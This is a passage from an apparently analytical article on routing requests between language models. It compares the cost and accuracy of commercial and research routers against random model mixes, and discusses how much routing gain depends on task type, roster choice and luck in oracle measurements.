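Suppose a task has a history of 100,000 tokens, and input costs $1 per million tokens on a cheap model and $5 on a strong one, with cached input at a tenth of those prices. Reading the history with the cheap model costs 1 cent per step if its cache is intact. With the strong model, the first reading costs 50 cents and later ones cost 5 cents. Reading the history therefore costs 50 times as much on the step where the task moves to the strong model, even though the list prices differ only by a factor of 5.

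This doesn't always make staying with the current model cheaper. *Switchcraft* (2026) replayed conversations in which models had to call tools, and assumed that each model kept its own cache. Staying with the current model whenever it was good enough cost 7.3% more than choosing a model again each turn, because an expensive model with a cache can still cost more than a cheap one without. Choosing only on the first turn cost 19.2% less than choosing each turn, but answers were 5.74 percentage points less accurate. Staying becomes more favorable as the conversation gets longer, because switching then costs more.

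### Tests outside NVIDIA

Most routing benchmarks provide little evidence about agents. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) points out that even LLMRouterBench, which includes 500 software problems, treats each problem as a single request, so a router can't change models partway through solving one.

*AgentRouter* (2026) compared routing methods on 2,400 tasks of 4 to 12 steps. A cascade modelled on FrugalGPT kept 96.8% of GPT-4o's task completion and cost 44.1% less. RouteLLM, which predicted the right model before each step, kept 94.2% and cost 31.4% less, so judging after an attempt was better on both measures. The cascade wasn't the best on either measure, though. A method that estimated the difficulty of the whole task kept 98.1% for a smaller saving, and another saved 52.7% with slightly lower quality.

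Those savings are less certain than they look. *TurnCost* (2026) criticises AgentRouter for specifying only the price of output tokens, which leaves out the cost of rereading the history after switching models, and makes a similar criticism of SWE-Router. The models were also old by 2026, and tasks of 4 to 12 steps are short compared with the work coding agents now do.

*TACIT-Switch* (2026) tested a trained router that can permanently hand a task from a cheap model to a strong one. The router bases its decision on the original task and signs of trouble in the work so far, and controlled experiments showed that each contributed something the other lacked. On data-analysis tasks, it had a higher success rate and a lower average cost than three other trained routers, although its lead in success rate over SWE-Router was small enough to be due to chance. Because the handoff is permanent, the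 operator keeps paying for the strong model through all the easy steps that follow, even if the cheap model needed help with only one difficult step.

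## The case for using two models and hardly routing

Every design so far rests on the assumption that the choice of model matters enough to justify a router. In tests by Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 percentage points below Claude Opus 5, the most accurate of 26 models, and cost 96% less. An operator who sends every request to Gemini already gets nearly all the savings that routers promise. A router could still improve accuracy if the two models failed on different requests and it could predict which ones, but supporters of minimal routing doubt that it can predict them often enough to matter.

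Their main premise is that current models are generalists. If the stronger model is at least as good at nearly everything, accuracy is no reason to send any kind of request to the weaker one, and the operator mostly has to decide how much to spend. The premise is disputed: Lee found the same summer that task type accounted for most of the available gain. If the premise holds, the operator should choose one or two models carefully and worry much less about how to divide requests between them.

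Each extra model also adds work that doesn't appear on the token bill. *LLM Model Routing Is Market Segmentation Disguised As A Cost Optimization* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, says a second model doubles the work of evaluation, debugging and prompt maintenance. For instance, tightening an instruction to help the small model can make the large one refuse too many requests.

### Six commercial routers against a weighted coin

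Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings in late August 2026. The 800 requests came from 17 benchmarks, with 100 in each of eight categories: coding, following instructions, knowledge, mathematics, question answering, office work, tool use and Humanity's Last Exam. Each router received the text of a request and named a model. Wang and colleagues then ran that model themselves, so every cost and score came from the same procedure.

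They compared each setting with a random router that chose between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same cost. Some of the routers couldn't choose Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google had released less than two weeks earlier, so they repeated the comparison with two OpenAI models from July, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two columns give each setting's difference from the random router in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

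| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 requests | Accuracy | Against Gemini and Opus | Against Luna and Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter auto, medium | $42.95 | 76.1% | −5.5 ± 2.1 | −3.9 ± 2.2 |
| OpenRouter auto, high | $68.83 | 77.9% | −4.0 ± 2.0 | −2.9 ± 2.3 |
| OpenRouter auto, extra high | $59.04 | 78.5% | −3.3 ± 2.0 | −2.2 ± 2.2 |
| OpenRouter beta, medium | $9.54 | 73.5% | −7.7 ± 2.5 | −4.1 ± 2.5 |
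| OpenRouter beta, high | $23.50 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.5 | −6.1 ± 2.3 |
| OpenRouter beta, extra high | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 ± 1.9 | −1.0 ± 1.8 |
| Azure, balanced | $15.69 | 72.8% | −8.4 ± 2.6 | −5.1 ± 2.5 |
| Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 | −1.3 ± 1.7 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.7 | −6.0 ± 2.5 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 | −1.6 ± 2.1 |
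| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 | +0.1 ± 2.1 |
| Nadir, two tiers | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 | +0.4 ± 2.4 |
| Nadir, three tiers | $114.83 | 80.6% | −1.8 ± 1.2 | −0.1 ± 2.4 |
| Orca, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 | −8.0 ± 2.6 |

Every setting fell short of the random mix of Gemini and Opus, by 1.0 to 10.5 points. Only vLLM Semantic Router's shortfall was small enough to be noise, and that router had an advantage because Wang and colleagues had fitted it to their own training requests. When they matched each router with the pair of models that suited its roster, five settings were within noise of a random mix and the other nine still fell short.

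At $10 per 1,000 requests, the random mix scored 81.2%, more than any of the 14 settings, although 13 of them cost more. At that price the mix is almost entirely Gemini, and much of the result comes from how well Gemini performs for its price. A router without access to Gemini could have chosen sensibly among its own models and still scored lower. The matched comparison is therefore the fairer test of the routers' decisions, while the first comparison is more useful to a customer deciding what to buy.

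The routers were also designed for different purposes. OpenRouter's router picks popular models, vLLM Semantic Router optimizes only for accuracy and has no way to save money, and Nadir offered only Claude models.

Li and colleagues found that the average accuracy of OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% below that of GPT-5, the best single model in their main roster. *RouterArena* (2025), a comparison of 12 routers, found that commercial routers tended to be more accurate than open-source ones but much more expensive, and that routers in general used cheap models too little.

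Older models provide an exception. In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026), Not Diamond scored 1.09 points above a random mix of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 at the same cost, while RouteLLM scored 1.30 points below a mix of GPT-4 and Mixtral. GPT-4 was 16 points more accurate than GPT-3.5 in that test, so a router had much more to gain than it has with Gemini and Opus. But an oracle router with Not Diamond's budget beat the random mix by 13.82 points.

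### Four patterns in the choices

Wang and colleagues looked for the causes in the routers' decisions. They defined a request's difficulty as the share of the 26 models that failed on it, and ranked models by a public index of ability. They then compared pairs of requests that differed in difficulty and went to models of different ability. They counted the pairs in which the harder request went to the stronger model, subtracted the number in which it went to the weaker one, and divided by the total number of pairs. The result, called gamma, is 1 if harder requests always go to stronger models and 0 if there is no relation.

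Gamma was low everywhere, a pattern Wang and colleagues call difficulty blindness. Microsoft's catalogue page for the Azure router, *model-router*, lists request complexity among the factors the router evaluates. Azure's quality setting had the highest gamma of the 14, but it was only 0.18.

The second pattern, length reversal, is a tendency to use cheaper models for long answers and more expensive models for short ones, even though requests that need long answers tend to be harder. The gamma between length and difficulty was 0.52. Five settings showed this pattern, three from OpenRouter and the quality settings of Azure and Not Diamond.

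Most routers also sent nearly all the requests from a given source to one model, a pattern Wang and colleagues call semantic matching. On a scale from 0 (the source has no bearing on the choice of model) to 1 (the source fully determines it), 13 of the 14 settings scored between 0.36 and 0.79. Some link is expected because some sources are harder than others, and even a router with perfect knowledge of difficulty scored 0.19 to 0.31. Within a source, however, the commercial routers showed little tendency to send harder requests to stronger models. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* describes an extreme case, a BERT-based router that sends all coding and mathematics to the most powerful model even when a simpler one would do.

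The last pattern is a poor roster. Orca spread the test over 96 models, many of them worse and more expensive than others it could have used. Nadir's rosters were small, but their cheap options were weak: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 offered less accuracy for their price than models from other companies. The evidence for this pattern is partly indirect. Wang and colleagues reason that a router that loses to a random mix of two good models must have either a bad roster or a bad way of choosing from it, but the loss alone doesn't show which.

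### Why the usual measure favours these choices

Researchers usually judge routers by accuracy at a given cost, and many routers maximise predicted accuracy minus a penalty for cost. Wang and colleagues argue that this objective rewards the first three patterns.

They explain difficulty blindness with the Rasch model, which is the item response formula given earlier with the discrimination fixed at 1. If the strong model has ability a and the cheap one has ability b, escalating a request of difficulty d raises the chance of a right answer by

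σ(a − d) − σ(b − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

With a = 2 and b = 0, as in the earlier example, the gain is 0.46 for a request of difficulty 1, but only 0.10 for a hard one of difficulty 4 or an easy one of difficulty −2.

The gain from escalating always peaks when a request's difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities, at d = (a + b)/2. As requests get harder, both models' chances of success fall, and the gain grows as long as the cheap model's chance falls faster. The curve σ is steepest where the chance is 50% and equally steep at equal distances on either side, so the two chances fall at the same rate at the midpoint. Beyond it, the strong model's chance falls faster and the gain shrinks towards zero. If the budget covers only a few escalations, the router should therefore use them on moderately hard requests.

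Wang and colleagues checked this with Opus 5 and a much weaker model, gpt-oss-20b. They sorted the requests by difficulty and escalated one fifth at a time. Escalating the second-hardest fifth raised accuracy by 6.3 points more than escalating the hardest fifth. The second-hardest fifth also gained more on SPROUT and LLMRouterBench, but not clearly on RouterBench.

Length reversal follows from per-token pricing. Suppose escalation would raise the chance of success by 20 points on each of two requests, but the strong model's answer would cost 1 cent on one and 50 cents on the other. Both right answers count equally, so the objective favours escalating the request with the shorter answer. In the test with gpt-oss-20b, escalating the 20% of requests with the shortest answers gave 59.5% accuracy at $1.03 per 1,000 requests. Escalating the hardest 20% gave accuracy 1.6 points higher but cost over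 60 times as much.

Wang and colleagues call this "accuracy hacking" and propose counting every answer at its model's average cost, because a router chooses the model but not the length of the answer. But an operator's bill depends on length, and getting more right answers for the same money is a real benefit. The objection is stronger from the user's side, because someone with a long, demanding task would routinely get the weaker model.

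A router can also score well by recognising a request's source, which is easier to predict than its difficulty and closely related to answer length. When Wang and colleagues charged actual costs, giving each source a fixed model beat random routing at the two lowest budgets, but the advantage disappeared when they charged average costs. Such a router may also fail on new work. If most of the mathematics in its training data is hard, it learns to send all mathematics, including simple sums, to the strong model.

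### How many models a roster needs

Wang and colleagues found that a larger roster, which can match requests of medium difficulty to a model of medium price, brought little benefit even under very favourable conditions. Their imaginary router knew each request's difficulty perfectly and chose its roster and thresholds on the test set itself. At every budget, the best roster of two models came within 1 point of the best roster of any size. However, the router always sent harder requests to more capable models, so the test could not measure the value of a specialist.

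A separate test for specialists extended the Rasch model so that each AI model could have up to eight strengths, which helped on requests with matching features. This reduced the average prediction error, measured as negative log-likelihood, from 0.27 to 0.24, which means the typical probability that the formula gave to the actual result rose from about 76% to 79%. The improvement is small, especially as the test used other models' results on the same request, which a real router would not have. But it is an average over all requests, and a router could still gain if specialities matter a great deal on a few of them.

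Other studies support choosing models carefully over adding more of them. Li and colleagues found that an oracle router gained less and less from each additional model, and that a small set of the most accurate models did better than a random set of the same size. In *LatentRouter* (2026), a study of models that also handle images, removing the strongest model hurt the router most, while removing the cheapest had little effect on the main score. Some researchers are still working with very large pools, and *FlexRouter* (2026) describes a system that selects complementary sets of models from one pool of 3,811 and another of 5,000.

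Li and colleagues also provide evidence against a very small roster. Their best router, choosing among 13 models, matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, while routers limited to two models had trouble saving money without losing accuracy. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* reports that on their roster of 20 small models, the best router averaged 71.94% and the best single model 68.01%. Neither roster had a cheap model as close to the top as Gemini 3.7 Flash is to Opus 5, and the gains from routing may have depended on not having one.

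*Routeability Before Routing* (Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the gain varies so much. The researchers tested 66 models on four benchmarks, and a simple predictor that used embeddings did worse than the best single model on three of them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, an oracle router scored 19 points above the best single model, but only 1.1% of the questions had a single best model. On a typical question, 55% of the models tied for the top score. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, 88% did. When so many models do equally well, the data contain little information about which one to prefer.

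Routing looked better on Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems on which fewer models tied. The router beat the best single model there by 1.4 points on average, although the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Larger rosters also helped. With rosters drawn at random from the 66 models, the router overtook the best of all 66 only once the roster had grown to 33. A random selection of seven often lacks the best models, which a careful operator would include, so this result is not strong evidence against using two models.

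### A router that avoids the patterns

Wang and colleagues then built their own router for Gemini and Opus. It uses SharedTrunkNet, the small network described earlier, to estimate difficulty from the activations of the open model Qwen3.5-27B, and sends a request to Opus when the estimate is above a threshold. They trained one version on all eight categories of request and the other on all but the category being tested. This table shows each version's difference from a random router in percentage points, along with the result for perfect knowledge of difficulty.

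| Pair and cost per 1,000 requests | Random router's accuracy | Familiar categories | New categories | Perfect knowledge of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Opus, $10 | 81.2% | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemini and Opus, $20 | 81.3% | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemini and Opus, $40 | 81.5% | −0.4 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b and Opus, $10 | 57.4% | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b and Opus, $20 | 59.3% | −2.8 | −1.9 | −3.8 |
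| gpt-oss-20b and Opus, $40 | 63.2% | −4.6 | −0.7 | −6.4 |

With Gemini and Opus, every difference was within noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen pair leaves little to gain from routing. With the much weaker gpt-oss-20b, there was plenty to gain, but routing on perfect difficulty information made the results worse, because the router spent its budget on the hardest requests, which also tended to have the longest answers. An oracle router would avoid that mistake because it uses information about which model will succeed, not just how hard the request is. The results are therefore stronger evidence against routing by difficulty alone than against routing in general.

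Difficulty was also hard to predict. The gamma between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.59 in familiar categories and 0.12 in new ones. Within a single source, it fell less, from 0.39 to 0.28. Ten times as much training data didn't raise the 0.28, which suggests that difficulty can be predicted only partly from a request's wording.

### Objections to the test

Wang and colleagues also scored their router with a measure that rewards it for sending hard requests to the stronger model, even those that no model can solve. In familiar categories, the router did this more often than chance at nearly every budget. Whether requests that no model can solve should go to the stronger model is a value judgement. Wang and colleagues believe that users would want the more capable model to try, and would ask that model themselves if they knew a weaker one had answered. An operator could reasonably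 reply that an expensive wrong answer is no better than a cheap one. Wang and colleagues accept this disagreement and treat that part of their measure as optional.

The judgement affects how much difficulty blindness matters, but not the comparison with random routing, which uses ordinary accuracy and actual costs. By the Rasch argument, the router that gets the most right answers for its money should skip many of the hardest requests, so a low gamma alone doesn't prove that the routing is bad.

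The test requests also differ from real traffic. All were in English, and each router saw only a single message. Each model answered each request only once, so luck can affect the results. Torti and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own tests. *Who Routes the Router* criticises existing router benchmarks more generally for their limited variety of tasks and unbalanced sets of models.

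Wang and colleagues chose Gemini and Opus after seeing how all 26 models had performed, but an operator has to choose before knowing how models will do on next month's requests. Going by the table of commercial routers, at $9.54 per 1,000 requests a mix of Gemini and Opus would score 81.2% and a mix of Luna and Sol 77.6%. This gap supports the claim that the roster matters more than the router, but it also means that an operator who hardly routes still has to keep testing new models.

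Fastino has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells an AI service called Pioneer, and Pioneer's *GLiNER2 for Agentic Information Extraction* promotes text classification with Fastino's own model as a "high-speed router for agentic systems", so poor results for other companies' routers may help Fastino. But Pioneer's *What an inference API should do* describes Fastino as a developer of specialised models, so the finding that models barely specialise doesn't obviously help its sales.

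### Reasons to route that accuracy does not measure

Specialised models may become more important again, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Pioneer claims that small models trained further on one well-defined task can match or outperform models such as GPT-4o at that task, at a fraction of the cost. Pioneer has a commercial interest in this claim, and GPT-4o is an old model. But if a company had a small model that read its invoices as well as Opus, it would want to send that model every invoice and nothing else. The tests on 26 general models provide little evidence about that case.

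Privacy rules can also decide where a request goes, as in the earlier hospital example, and a random router can't follow them. Microsoft's router supports deployments that keep processing within a particular group of regions, and NVIDIA promotes its Switchyard software partly as a way to control where AI and data run. But routing also creates a privacy risk, because the record of which model answered can reveal that a request was about a sensitive topic. In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage*, Not Diamond's choices had a maximum leakage score of 0.338. Replacing half of them with random choices reduced the score to 0.171, and always using one model reduced it to zero.

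Outages are a reason to have a backup model, preferably from another company, but not to predict anything.

The strongest practical reason to route may be that some errors do far more harm than others. In Wang and colleagues' test, raising the budget for the mix of Gemini and Opus from $10 to about $120 per 1,000 requests raised its accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5%. That works out to about $8.50 for each of the 13 extra correct answers, which is far too much for a trivia question but very little for a question about a drug dose. A random router doesn't distinguish between the two, and a benchmark that counts every error equally doesn't measure the benefit of a router that does.

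## How much of the possible gain lies in the type of task

A per-request predictor is worth building only if the text of a request reveals more about which model will succeed than its category does. Lee found that the category alone accounts for most of the possible gain from routing. Other researchers have tried to achieve the remaining gain with far more data and more elaborate routers, but have achieved little of it.

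### Twenty-one routers with nearly the same score

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Four already existed, including RouterBench and SPROUT. The researchers built the fifth, Nine-by-30k, from 57 datasets and nine models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained all the methods on the same requests and tried them with up to six embedding models.

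When only accuracy counted, the five best methods were 0.22 percentage points apart on average, and none of the differences the researchers could test was statistically significant. The nearest-neighbours method averaged 76.95%, just behind the leader's 77.01%. It came first or second on four of the five benchmarks and within 0.02 points of first on the other. CARROT averaged 76.68%. A few methods did clearly worse, including IRT-Router at 72.37% and Hybrid LLM at 66.12%.

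An oracle router scored 11.4 to 37.2 points above the best single model on these benchmarks and 10.6 to 29.4 points above the best router tested.

Lu and colleagues checked whether the routers just needed better training. They raised the number of training requests from 23,027 to 302,371, used a larger embedding model, and trained the embedding model together with the router. Together, the three changes improved eight methods by an average of 1.24 points, and no single change added half a point. The eight methods still averaged 13.27 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbours matched their average of 69.38% with the extra data and the larger embedding model but no training of its own.

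They attribute this to routers mostly learning which models are good overall. When few models answered a request correctly, the successes were spread fairly evenly across the available models, but the routers still chose the best overall models about as often as they did for other requests.

The routers' disagreements fit this explanation too. Two leading routers could choose different models on as many as 70% of requests, yet accuracy typically differed by only 0.3 to 0.6 points between any two routers. Each router got some requests right that the other got wrong, in nearly equal numbers. If one had learned something useful that the other lacked, it should have had more of these successes.

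A more direct test takes two models, one that got a request right and one that got it wrong, and checks which the router rated higher. On Nine-by-30k, the nearest-neighbour router rated the right one higher 66.5% of the time, and eleven other routers did so between 63.7% and 66.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, but a lead this small could come largely from ranking the models in the same order for every request, because better models are right more often.

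This doesn't prove that requests contain no useful information beyond their category. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* points out that a router's failure shows the limits only of methods of its kind, and the 21 methods did not include Varshney and colleagues' router, which uses a large model's activations. Yang and colleagues' shuffling test also showed that trained models could tell easier problems from harder ones within a single source, so requests contain at least some information beyond the category.

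### What the routers pick up

Li and colleagues tested the leading routers on the 20 small models in LLMRouterBench, which covers 33 models and 21 datasets. The best routers scored about as well as a table that gives each dataset the model that scored highest on it. Replacing a large embedding model with one of only 22.7 million parameters made no significant difference, as one would expect if the router only has to tell mathematics from code.

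Torti and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour router behaves like a table that assigns one model to each source. On average, 95.5% of a request's 100 nearest neighbours on RouterBench came from the same source as the request, and 97.3% on SPROUT, so averaging the neighbours' results is close to averaging the results of the whole source. A table with one model per source, or per topic within a source, stayed competitive with much more complex routers. The nearest-neighbour router gained only a little on the requests where its choice differed from that of the per-topic table.

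Both approaches usually fail when only a few models can answer a request correctly. On 410 requests in Li and colleagues' test set, or 11.9% of the total, at most three of the 20 models were right. Avengers, which groups similar requests and assigns each group a model, got 24.6% of these right, and a trained router called EmbedLLM got 23.2%. Picking a model at random would have got at most 15% right.

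Requests unlike the training data are a harder test, because the router can't identify their source. Torti and colleagues ran a test with one source removed at a time, and for it they also built a cruder router, Family Adaptation. It estimates how much a new request resembles each known source, then predicts each model's score by averaging its results on those sources, weighted by resemblance. If a request looks 70% like GSM8K and 30% like MMLU, a model's results on GSM8K count for 70% of its predicted score.

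| Average score on unfamiliar sources | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours, text embeddings | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Family Adaptation, text embeddings | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Nearest neighbours, activations | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Family Adaptation, activations | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

The scores are accuracy minus a penalty for cost, as in the earlier comparison. With either kind of input, a blend of broad averages scored higher than detailed evidence from individual neighbours. As with the other routers in this test, the advantage came from saving money.

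The activations also changed which requests counted as similar. On SPROUT, the share of neighbours with the same answer format as the request rose from 58.9% to 90.2%. Answer format is also a way to categorise requests, though few people would think to include it in a table of task types.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some routers may behave like lookup tables because the task type contains nearly all the useful information, or because routers do not yet use the rest. Lee's results favour the first explanation, since a table by task type recovered 21 of the 29 items that routing could gain. Lu and colleagues found most of the remaining gap in a minority of hard requests, and Wang and colleagues found that current models hardly specialise.

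The studies measured different distances, however, and on different rosters.

| Study | Roster | Oracle's lead | Lead measured over | Scored on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 14 models on sale in August 2026 | 9.9 points | Best single model | No |
| *The Routing Plateau* | 9 to 112 models, depending on the benchmark | 10.6 to 29.4 points | Best router | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | 20 small models | About 20 points | Best router | Yes |

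Lee measured the gap from the best single model, so it includes everything a task-type table can recover. Lu and colleagues measured from routers that had already learned roughly what such a table contains, so little of the remaining gap was due to task type. Measured their way, Lee's gap shrinks to the 8 items that the table doesn't recover, or 2.7 points.

Their finding about hard requests is also weaker evidence about categories than it may seem. They call a request hard if at most three models get it right, or at most 30% of a larger roster. Such requests made up 8.5% to 43.2% of each benchmark but 53.3% to 80.7% of the gap. If only one of nine models can answer a request, a router that picks at random will choose wrongly eight times out of nine, compared with once in nine when eight models can answer. Any imperfect router will therefore lose most where few models succeed, whether or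 not those requests belong to a recognisable type.

The number of such requests depends on the roster. When Lu and colleagues kept only requests that at least half the models got right, the oracle's lead over the best router fell from 11.3 to 2.8 points on RouterBench and from 14.3 to 5.7 on Nine-by-30k. The stronger the models, the more requests most of them can answer. Lee's best single model scored 83%, while the best routers on Nine-by-30k scored about 68%, so a smaller remainder in Lee's study is unsurprising.

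Rosters also differ in how specialised their models are. Li and colleagues chose small models of similar size, including ones built for programming and finance, and left out datasets on which all of them did badly. That is a good way to study complementary skills, but it provides little evidence about general models that are each competent at nearly everything.

*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) compares light and heavy additional training under more controlled conditions. After light training, chance alone could produce much of the apparent gap between versions of a model, and no practical way of combining them clearly improved results. Heavier training on different datasets created real specialists, and routing then improved results where their strengths differed.

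*VidRouteBench* (2026), a study of AI video generators, found strengths that a router could partly predict from the prompt. The same analysis found almost no such strengths among twelve closed models tested on RewardBench, a benchmark for judging answers. The paper attributes the difference to the video roster's mix of cheap and expensive settings, since a prompt reveals a lot about whether the cheap setting will be good enough.

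The best single model, the baseline for measuring routing gains, can change with the scoring method. Lee compared ten reasonable ways of scoring the same results, and five different models came out on top. Leaving out answers that hit the token limit, for instance, put Qwen3.7 Plus first and reduced the oracle's lead in one run from 10.5 points to 7.3. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each model then has a slightly different set of items. Still, some of the apparent gap in skill may reflect how often a model hit the limit.

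### Source and type

Each of Lee's task types came from a single source, so the table could overstate how much of the possible gain lies in the type of task. A dataset has quirks of format and marking that a broader type of work doesn't share.

Nine-by-30k has broader categories. In its reading and question-answering group, which combines 18 datasets, the oracle led the best router by 15.6 points, compared with 6.5 in mathematics. A category this broad leaves much of the possible gain unexplained for that set of models.

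But even when each category was a single dataset, the table for Li and colleagues' small models recovered only about a sixth of the possible gain, as did the best routers. Lee's task-type table recovered nearly three quarters. Confusing source with type can't explain the difference, because both tables assigned one model to each source.

Lee chose models and scored on the same 294 items, which probably accounts for some of it. The stronger set of models probably accounts for more. Neither study shows how much each contributes.

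### How many of the oracle's answers are lucky

An oracle also gets credit for answers that are correct by luck, which are more likely when there are more models to choose from. Lee used one method to check for this, and Lu and colleagues used another.

The oracle's lead persisted across Lee's two runs. It was 31 items in the first run, 25 in the second, and 29 under the stricter rule that an answer must be right both times. The part of the lead beyond task type is less certain. In the first run alone, the table recovered 19 of the 31 items and left 12, compared with 8 left under the stricter rule. Seven of those 8 were programming problems, where results also changed most between runs. About 12% of the model-item pairs in programming switched between right and wrong, compared with about 4% elsewhere.

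Lu and colleagues collected ten new answers from each of the nine models to all 5,000 test requests in Nine-by-30k, and counted a model as correct on a request if most of its ten answers were correct. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. The best router scored 68.4%, so 93% of the original gap between it and the oracle remained.

Both rules have flaws that show up in an extreme case. Suppose 14 models each have an independent 20% chance of answering a request correctly. A router that chooses one model can't have more than a 20% chance of getting a correct answer.

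| How the oracle earns credit | Oracle's expected score |
|---|---|
| Some model is right on its only attempt | 96% |
| Some model is right on both of two attempts | 44% |
| Some model is right on more than half of ten attempts | 9% |

Two runs remove much of the luck, but a good deal remains. Majority voting overcorrects here, giving an estimate below what a router could achieve. On other requests its estimate is too high, because a model that is right 70% of the time has an 85% chance of being right in a majority of runs, and then counts as fully correct.

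The 93% is also uncertain because Lu and colleagues kept the router's old score of 68.4% instead of rescoring its choices under the new rule, which could have raised or lowered it. Even so, the oracle's score fell by only one point when luck counted for much less. This is strong evidence that most of the 14-point gap comes from real differences between those nine models.

*VidRouteBench* uses a cleaner method. It picks the best option for each prompt from one set of generated videos and scores that choice on another set, so an option gets no credit for a lucky first result. Only 47% of the gap remained on the second set. The method would also work for text, but the 47% figure doesn't apply there because video quality varies a lot from one attempt to the next.

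### What is still in dispute

Once luck, rosters and baselines are taken into account, the studies consistently show that existing routers mostly exploit broad categories. Their results differ on how much gain remains beyond that. For Lee's current models, it is limited to a handful of items, mostly programming problems with unstable results. For the cheaper models in Nine-by-30k, it is more than 13 points, which seem to be real but which no method can yet predict. Nobody has run the ten-answer check on a large set of requests with a roster like Lee's.

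Lee also disagrees with Wang and colleagues about specialisation, although they tested several of the same models in the same summer. This may be partly because they measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured how much accounting for specialities improved their predictions across all models and requests, while Lee compared 14 models to find the best one for each type of task. A strength that only one model has would barely change the predictions on average, but it could determine which model came first for a type of task in Lee's table. Lee also had the advantage of choosing the best models after seeing the results.

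### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would draw each task type from several sources. For example, a researcher could choose a model for programming using two programming datasets, then test the choice on a third. If the gain vanished on the third, the table's choices reflected the particular datasets rather than the task type. Wang and colleagues' test had about twice as many benchmarks as categories, so existing data might be enough for a small version.

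Each model would answer every request about ten times. Half the answers would serve to pick the oracle's model and the other half to score it, as in *VidRouteBench*. On requests that played no part in choosing or training anything, the researcher could then compare five ways of picking a model:

1. the best single model
2. a table by task type
3. a table by source
4. a per-request predictor
5. the oracle with split answers

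The difference between the first and second routers measures the gain from knowing the type of task, and the difference between the second and third measures how much knowing the dataset adds. If the predictor beat both tables, the text of a request would contain useful information beyond its category. Any remaining gap between the predictor and the oracle would come from real model skill that the predictor couldn't foresee. A sixth router that used activations or a first attempt could test whether richer evidence closes any of that gap.

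The test would have to be much larger than Lee's. Suppose two routers get different results on 10% of requests. With 294 requests, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 3.6 points, which is larger than the remainder in dispute. With 1,000 requests, the margin is about 2 points, and reducing it to half a point would take about 15,400 requests.

These tests would cost less than one might expect. Running Lee's 14 models once on 294 items cost $51.56, or about 18 cents per item for all 14. At that rate, getting ten answers from each model to 1,000 similar requests would cost about $1,750, and the larger test would cost about $27,000.

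Real traffic is the hardest part to add because most of it has no answer key, so people have to judge the answers. Customers send half-finished thoughts, long documents and follow-up questions. A company could start with a random sample of its own requests, remove personal data, and have people compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The sample has to be random because the requests that are easy to mark are also the most like a benchmark.

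## Whether models know in advance what they will get right

Self-triage depends on a model predicting which requests it will get wrong. Three abilities can be confused here: estimating its overall accuracy (for instance, that it gets about 80% of questions right), distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't, and judging an answer it has already written. Passing on the right requests before attempting them requires the second ability. An estimate of overall accuracy helps with setting a threshold, but it doesn't identify which requests to pass on.

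### A correct average and a useless choice

Suppose a model can answer 80 of 100 requests correctly, and that it keeps 80 and passes on 20. In each row of this table the number it keeps is exactly right, but it picks the requests with different skill:

| Invented example | Kept, right | Kept, wrong | Passed on, could have answered | Passed on, would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
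| Some skill (AUC of 0.7) | 68 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Perfect choice | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If the model chooses at random which 20 requests to pass on, 20% of the answers it gives are wrong, the same share as if it had kept everything, and 16 of the 20 requests it passes on didn't need a stronger model. Good calibration doesn't prevent this. A model that states an 80% chance of being right for all 100 requests is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help to choose which ones to pass on.

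AUC measures how well scores separate successes from failures, with 0.5 no better than guessing. The middle row assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, scores with an AUC of 0.7, close to several of the results below, catch only 8 of the 20 failures.

A poorly calibrated model can still choose well, as Llama did with its confidence token on MMLU.

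Real models can also be right about their average accuracy but wrong about particular tasks. One of the models that Yang and colleagues trained for self-triage kept 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions about whether to keep a problem were correct, fewer than if it had kept them all. In *Act or Escalate?*, GPT-5-mini's apparent estimate of its own accuracy, inferred from how often it referred decisions to a person, averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%. But the estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of possibly toxic comments, and these errors cancelled out in the average.

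### The first studies

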